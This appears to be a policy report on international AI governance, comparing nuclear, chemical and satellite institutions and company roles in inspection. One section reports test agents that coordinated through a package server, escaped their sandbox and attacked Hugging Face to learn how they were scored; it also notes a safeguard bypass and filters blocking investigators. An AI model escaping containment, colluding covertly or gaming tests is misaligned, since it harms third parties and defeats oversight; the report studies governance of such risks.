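An agency modelled on the IAEA would need inspection rights from the start, or a way to acquire them. It could begin with promises that inspectors can already check fairly well, such as limits on the number of chips at declared data centres. It would also need specialists whom companies now pay very highly, and members willing to let those specialists see trade secrets.

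A joint laboratory would apply the idea behind the 1946 plan for an authority that would do the dangerous work itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium to develop the most advanced AI, whose members would ban such work everywhere else. As in the 1946 plan, this would make violations easier to recognise. But governments would have to take the work away from companies that have already invested hundreds of billions of dollars, then find and stop anyone who carried on.

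A laboratory without a monopoly would be much easier to create. Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954, and it has never needed the power to inspect other laboratories. Its budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so an AI laboratory with a similar budget could not keep up with the largest companies. It could study safety methods and train examiners from countries that have none, meeting part of the need Accascina identified, but it would not restrain private developers.

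### The case for a weak universal body

The most persuasive reason to start with a body that includes every country but has few powers is that the IAEA started this way and was ready when states wanted more. Its founders failed at disarmament, and its early inspectors had little to do, but by 1968 the inspectors had written rules and learned how to apply them. An AI body could likewise spend its first years agreeing on definitions, receiving incident reports and practising inspections in countries that volunteered. If an accident then changed what governments would accept, the body would already have a director and voting rules.

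Wide membership also matters for verification, because developers can rent computing power in many countries and a violator would look for one that had not joined. Countries that helped write the rules are more likely to report what is on their territory. Critics of the club can already quote Fu, who condemned countries for "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique" in technology.

The IAEA's history also counts against this plan. Its inspectors did not gain the right to cover whole countries until more than a decade after its founding, and then only in states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI models may change radically in that time. The superpowers also built most of their arsenals during the agency's early years, and the agency had no power over those weapons. A weak AI body might satisfy the demand for action while the competition continued.

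Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, makes a related objection to the September call. He told the news agency AWP, whose report cash.ch published, that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing laws and make developers liable. Governments can do both, though officials busy with a new institution have less time for enforcement.

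### The case for a stronger club

A small group of countries can agree on demanding rules because it doesn't need the consent of the least willing country. If the group controls something other countries want, they may later accept the rules to get it.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a club of countries that export nuclear technology. It began after India's 1974 test, when seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, started meeting privately in London. They agreed on conditions for sales, and in 1992 the enlarged group decided to supply reactors and fuel to non-nuclear states only if they accepted comprehensive safeguards. The group has no inspectors of its own and relies on the IAEA's. Its members can also make exceptions for an important customer, as they did in 2008 when they exempted India at Washington's urging.

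The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, is an even stronger example. It has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. It examines countries' laws and publishes lists of the countries that fall short, and banks then treat business with those countries as risky. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, though most are not full members.

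The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested a similar approach for AI. He argued that accepting the principles of the Paris call should be a condition of access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, which reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by late November. The signatories gave no timetable or penalties when they announced it, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). A market condition would add a penalty, because a developer that refused an independent evaluation could not sell in the countries that required one.

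Europe is a large enough market for this to matter. The September signatories also have influence because one of them, the Netherlands, licenses exports of the machines that every maker of advanced chips needs. But using that power against American companies would start a serious dispute with Washington, and the machines contain American parts.

Restricting market access also does not let a club control a model that a company keeps for its own use. A developer could use its most dangerous model to do research or improve the next model, and sell only a weaker one that passes the tests. Inspecting the stronger model requires the consent of the government where the company is based, which for most frontier developers is the United States or China.

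A club made up mainly of the United States and China would have that authority, and the two could settle terms faster than 193 states. It would probably also protect their lead in AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the nuclear powers. Both countries would have to accept inspection of their own developers, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union did not accept inspection of their bomb factories when they wrote that treaty.

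AI governance could combine a universal body with smaller groups of states. The nuclear system had both a universal inspectorate and a suppliers' club, and each made up for something the other lacked. The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance already moving on three tracks: coalitions of like-minded states, the American-Chinese arrangement on incidents, and the UN's universal processes. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024 without China.

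Separate bodies let each government consent only to what it can accept, and a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. But companies may have to satisfy several sets of rules, or may choose the most lenient set. The bodies would work better together if they shared definitions of "incident" and "frontier model". A universal forum could provide these definitions even if the United States allowed it to do nothing else.

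The case for inspection by a club of countries is stronger in 2026 than the case for inspection by a universal body, because club members can make evaluation a condition of sales without waiting for unanimous agreement at the UN. A universal body is the better candidate for handling incident reports and including countries that would otherwise have no say. Neither can inspect the strongest American and Chinese models until those governments agree.

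### What to offer in return for inspection

The nuclear offer worked because many states wanted reactors, medical isotopes and trained scientists, and suppliers could refuse to provide them. An AI offer should also be something that states want and suppliers can withhold. Unlike the reactor supplied to India, it should not spread the danger it is meant to control.

Access to AI models is a poor incentive for countries to accept inspections. Anyone can already download many good models without being inspected, and offering the most capable ones would spread the models that governments are worried about.

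Training and computing time would be safer for the body to offer its members. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network has 27 centres for AI training and cooperation, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund. Earlier UN plans mentioned credits for computing time and shared regional centres. Countries could use these to test models in their own languages, where the UN's scientific panel has warned that the models may be less safe. Such help would attract many members, but most of them have few large data centres to inspect.

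Help with security would interest more governments. At the Barbados summit, a UN official said rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI and related incidents, while low-income countries have six. A body could send experts after an attack and warn members early about software flaws that AI models had found. Rich countries need such warnings too. The body would have to limit who received them, since an attacker could use an early warning to find the flaw. Withholding help from a country under attack would mostly hurt its hospitals and businesses.

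Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to reactors. They are scarce and valuable, a supplier can refuse to sell them, and inspectors would want to count them. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" relies on a similar exchange. The United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call, is building very large data centres with American chips and might accept monitoring to secure its supply. The United States already attaches conditions to some chip exports. It could later let an international body check compliance, as it handed over its reactor inspections in the 1960s. Washington would lose some control, but buyers might cooperate more readily with inspectors from an organisation they belonged to.

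None of this would persuade the United States or China to open their own developers to inspection, because both countries already have chips, experts and models. But each lacks a reliable view of the other's most advanced work, which an international body could provide only by inspecting developers in both.

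## Companies as parties to an international body

Inspectors who want to see the most advanced AI work in the United States or China will mostly have to visit private companies. The nuclear negotiators of the 1940s, by contrast, were dealing with programmes that governments owned. DuPont built the reactors that made plutonium for the American bomb, but the US government owned the plant and the plutonium, and American law barred anyone else from owning such material until 1964. The Soviet programme belonged entirely to the state. Any promise either government made about its bombs was therefore a promise to control its own property.

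A government that makes a promise about frontier AI in 2026 has to make it on behalf of companies, because they own most of the models and employ most of the people who understand them. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) points out that private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures. A government can't report an incident that a company has not noticed or disclosed.

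### Member, inspected company or adviser

A company could join a governance body as a member. It would accept the rules itself, pay dues and vote, and the other members could expel it. Alternatively, its government could sign a treaty and pass a law that makes the company admit inspectors. The company would then have duties but no vote. Or the company could act only as an adviser, commenting on drafts and giving evidence, as company leaders did when they spoke to the Security Council in September.

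These roles have different consequences when a company hides an accident. A member has broken a promise to other companies, which can expel it but cannot search its offices. An inspected company has broken a national law, so prosecutors can demand its records. An adviser has broken no promise. The companies that signed the Paris declaration in November fit none of these roles, because no organisation checks whether they keep their promises.

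Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes one way companies could be subject to inspection. Each government would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would harmonize the national rules and monitor them. If a company refused to comply, a government could stop it from buying large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield expected such rules to cover only the five to ten biggest companies.

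### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, one of them unreleased. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents' only intended link to the outside was an internal server that supplied software packages. Some of the test tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They used the package server as a message board, exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

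The dates below come mostly from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who had the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet through the package server | An OpenAI team sees some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
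| 5 July | Staff find that someone has taken administrator control of the package server | OpenAI, which tells the server's developer about the flaw the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know whose agents they are |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement | Police and the public know of the attack but not its source |
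| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

The first officials to hear of the attack therefore heard about it from the victim. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). It is still unclear which agencies OpenAI told, and when. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. But Congressman Casar (2026) complained in September that OpenAI's written reply to his questions named no agency. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a cybersecurity subcommittee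 were still asking for a briefing, according to a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026).

On 5 July, six days before the break-in began, OpenAI knew that its package server had been compromised, and it had already traced earlier suspicious activity to a hacking test. If OpenAI had had to report any failure of containment, an outside body could have started asking questions before anyone was harmed. No reporting law could have made OpenAI identify itself as the attacker before 20 July, because it did not know until then.

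American law did not require this. California, New York and Illinois make developers report "critical safety incidents", but three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met every part of that test. California's emergency office later said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Under a law written this way, officials must know how serious an incident is before they can demand the information they need to judge its seriousness.

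The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen an AI law the company had opposed. Axios' *Scoop* reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration's new AI framework had a similar gap, with no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by unreleased models.

The independent investigation also depended on OpenAI's consent. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at its offices for a total of six days, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they said they had noted any important removals. They learned a great deal about the agents, but the terms of the investigation excluded the company's own response and the events of May, so they could not say whether managers had ignored warnings. According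 to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved, and could take months.

### Nuclear operators as members

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO's review teams visit each plant and report to its management. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an industry account, explains that if a utility is slow to fix a problem, INPO takes the matter to a governing body made up of the utilities' chief executives. INPO also rates each plant, and the rating affects what the owner pays for insurance.

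In 2010 INPO's chief executive said that a typical American plant ran at 91 per cent of its capacity and had no automatic shutdowns a year, compared with 63 per cent and seven shutdowns a year in the early 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government regulator had also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earned more from plants that ran reliably.

INPO's record at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, suggests that peer pressure needs a regulator's backing. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left.

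The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extended the idea abroad after Chernobyl. The Christian Science Monitor's *NUCLEAR EXPERTS UNITE TO PREVENT FUTURE ACCIDENTS* (1989) reported that 150 operating authorities from 31 countries met in Moscow that May to sign WANO's charter. Private utilities, state companies and Soviet authorities joined as reactor operators, so their governments did not have to negotiate a treaty. Within two years, every Soviet plant had sent staff to plants in the West and hosted Western staff. WANO now has more than 125 members, which run more than 460 reactors.

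WANO's members send accident reports to a regional centre, such as those in Atlanta and Moscow, which edits them and passes them to every other member. WANO does not publish its reviews of individual plants. In World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*, its outgoing chairman, Tom Mitchell, said that operators do best when they can talk openly and directly with each other. He also said that WANO had stayed united through the war in Ukraine, in which soldiers occupied a nuclear power plant.

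WANO's sanctions are weaker than INPO's because its members work under many different regulators. If an operator ignores a review, WANO can return, write a special report and finally confront the company's board. WANO was also slow to review every commercial plant, taking from its first review in 1992 until the end of 2009.

The owner of the Fukushima plant belonged to WANO when a tsunami caused the accident there in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how staff ran a plant and left out its design, including whether it could withstand such a wave. The association said that Fukushima was not its failure but had exposed gaps. Its members then voted unanimously to review some aspects of design, visit more often and introduce sanctions. WANO had sent out recommendations within six days of the accident, and every other nuclear plant in the world replied within two months. Because the reviews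 are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how many other accidents, if any, they have prevented.

An AI association modelled on WANO would have been useful in July. WANO has a form for serious events whose causes are not yet understood but which may require other operators to act at once. OpenAI could have sent one after 5 July. Anthropic and Meta, which disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI did, might then have checked their own test environments sooner. An association could also help the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Developers could agree in advance to give trusted investigators access in an emergency.

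AI companies have more reason than nuclear operators to keep quiet about incidents. In 1989 a plant in Hungary gained nothing when one in Japan had trouble, because the two did not compete for customers. AI companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and an incident report can reveal how capable an unreleased model is. They would probably share a software flaw that threatens all of them much more readily than the training method that made a model exploit it.

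AI companies already have some industry bodies to build on. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its members have agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend building crisis coordination into existing industry bodies. The American and Chinese groups could connect through a system modelled on WANO's regional centres, in which each company would report to a centre in its own country and the centres would exchange the reports that both sides need.

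### Intelsat's linked agreements

WANO has no government members, so it can't pass laws or impose limits. The satellite organisation Intelsat, founded in 1964, included both governments and companies. Under its permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, each government signed one agreement, and either the government or a telecommunications operator it had chosen signed a second. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose. Many other countries chose their state telephone authority.

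Governments met in an assembly, where each had one vote on general policy. A board drawn mainly from the operators decided which satellites to buy and how to run them. An operator's investment depended on how much it used the system, and its votes on the board depended on its investment, usually up to a limit of 40 per cent. An operator that failed to pay could lose its rights. Its government then had to take its place, choose another operator or leave.

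Intelsat succeeded as a business. It had satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans by 1969, and its membership grew to more than 100 countries before it became a private company in 2001. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival, Intersputnik. Intelsat needed no inspectors because it owned the satellites and could refuse to connect a ground station that did not meet its standards. It also shared with its members the inventions from its own research contracts, so secrecy caused less trouble than it would among AI developers.

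For AI, governments could sign an agreement that sets limits and defines what counts as an incident, while developers sign a linked agreement on testing methods, dues and emergency contacts. A developer that broke the second agreement would put its government's membership at risk, which would give the government a reason to step in. Allocating votes by investment would be a mistake because the companies with the most computing power would have the most say over their own limits.

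Intelsat's members also needed each other in a way that AI companies do not. A telephone company needed a partner on the other side of the Atlantic to carry calls across it, whereas OpenAI can sell its models without Alibaba's help. Linked agreements would therefore need to offer developers something they cannot easily get alone, such as test results that many countries accept, which would save them from repeating the same evaluation in each market.

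### Chemical plants under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Many ordinary products contain chemicals that can also be used to make poison gas, such as an ingredient of mustard gas that is used in inks. Negotiators therefore had to cover thousands of commercial plants whose owners had no interest in weapons.

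Chemical companies helped design the inspections required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their representatives met government officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra in 1989, and several governments held trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors needed to see. The companies wanted to avoid any association with poison gas, and they preferred rules they had helped write. In 1997 the main American industry association urged the Senate to approve the treaty.

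Only states are members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants. Each state declares its relevant plants and passes laws that make the owners cooperate. Inspectors usually give commercial plants two to five days' notice, then check records and equipment and sometimes take samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to collect only the information they need and has a separate annex on confidentiality. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year among roughly 5,000 eligible plants. At that rate, the average plant would be inspected about once every 20 years, though riskier plants were inspected more often. An AI inspectorate would have only five to ten frontier developers to cover, so it could be much smaller and still keep staff at each one permanently.

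A company that obstructs Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can face penalties under its own country's law. If a state breaks the treaty, the other members can suspend its rights, as they did to Syria in 2021. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave chemical companies another reason to want their governments to join.

The United States weakened its own obligations under the Chemical Weapons Convention with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Any member state can request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none ever has.

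By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments committed the worst violations since the treaty took effect. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, and Britain found Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. No routine inspection of a commercial plant is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. The inspections may have deterred governments from hiding weapons programmes in commercial plants, but they could not stop a government that kept its weapons elsewhere.

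AI companies could also help to design inspections before any treaty exists. A developer could let a mixed team of foreign and domestic inspectors practise on an old model. This could teach both the developer and the inspectors which records matter and which secrets need protection. Chemical inspectors have a large advantage over AI inspectors because they can check a company's records against samples. For now, most of the evidence about a training run would come from the developer's own records.

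Getting the two most important governments to agree would be harder. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

### The June directive to Anthropic

The American government can already control what a developer does with a model. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* explains that the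 company could not check users' nationality in real time, and says the shutdown lasted 18 days. Accascina reports that after two weeks the Commerce Department let about 100 American institutions use the more capable model.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said that the flaws this method uncovered were minor and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have had evidence it did not share.

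Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The order also shows the limits of a company's promise to an international body. If Anthropic had promised foreign inspectors full access on 11 June, it would have had to shut them out the next day because they were foreign nationals. Companies can therefore offer access only as long as their government permits it. An agreement would need an exemption for inspectors, which only the government could grant.

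The directive also weakens the argument that companies are too powerful for governments to control. Anthropic objected publicly but complied the same day. The American government did lack information about OpenAI's tests in July.

### Training pauses that outsiders cannot check

Developers announced several pauses in the second half of 2026. OpenAI says that on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack. Three days later, Sam Altman said the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation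 of its most capable models. On 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

All of these pauses were voluntary, and each company chose when its own would end. Outsiders can confirm that a company has not released a model. Confirming that it has stopped training one is much harder, because the same chips can keep serving customers and using electricity after training stops. Outsiders would need a full audit of the work the chips did.

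Anthropic's delay is even harder to confirm, because outsiders would have to know when the company would otherwise have begun. An inspector could read its earlier plans and interview staff. But a company might announce a delay it needed anyway, for example because its chips arrived late, though nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this. A better promise would include a start date, the size of run it covers and the safety work that must come first, so that an inspector could check each part.

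Many people in the industry want more than voluntary pauses. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. In September KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that three state lawmakers had asked AI companies for an industry-wide safety agreement.

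### Antitrust law, capture and developers outside

Companies that agreed to delay their models could break antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell. A good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that a society of engineers could not ban competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to unsafe work. Sharing a warning about a software flaw is much less risky than agreeing on a release date, and in 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats. Congress could pass a similar exemption for AI safety. It would be simpler for governments to set the limits themselves, because companies would then be following a government rule and would not need an agreement with each other.

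Member companies may also capture the body that oversees them. They pay for it, supply its experts and could write rules that suit large companies but ruin small ones. Keeping companies out does not remove this danger, since a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the plant's owner, the government and its regulators. Confidential peer review is reasonable for lessons and near misses. But a company should not vote on whether it has broken a limit, and reports of serious incidents should go to a public authority as well as to the company's competitors.

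Chinese companies would be less independent members than American ones. Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and the Chinese government could tell several companies how to vote. American companies can criticise their government and take it to court, though the June directive shows that they may have to obey first. WANO had both private utilities and Soviet state bodies as members from the start. This caused little trouble because plant managers could use good advice no matter who employed the adviser, and little depended on votes. An AI association could likewise admit state-influenced companies so that members can exchange warnings, but it should not let any company's vote decide a question in which its government has a strong interest.

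A developer could also refuse to join. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, partly because reactors are impossible to hide and their owners need licences and insurance. AI developers have fewer such needs, but most want advanced chips, large customers or space in someone else's data centre, and those suppliers and customers could insist on membership. This would work less well on a developer that builds on a model anyone can download. A military laboratory that trains models for its own use may not need customers or insurance, and only its government can let inspectors in.
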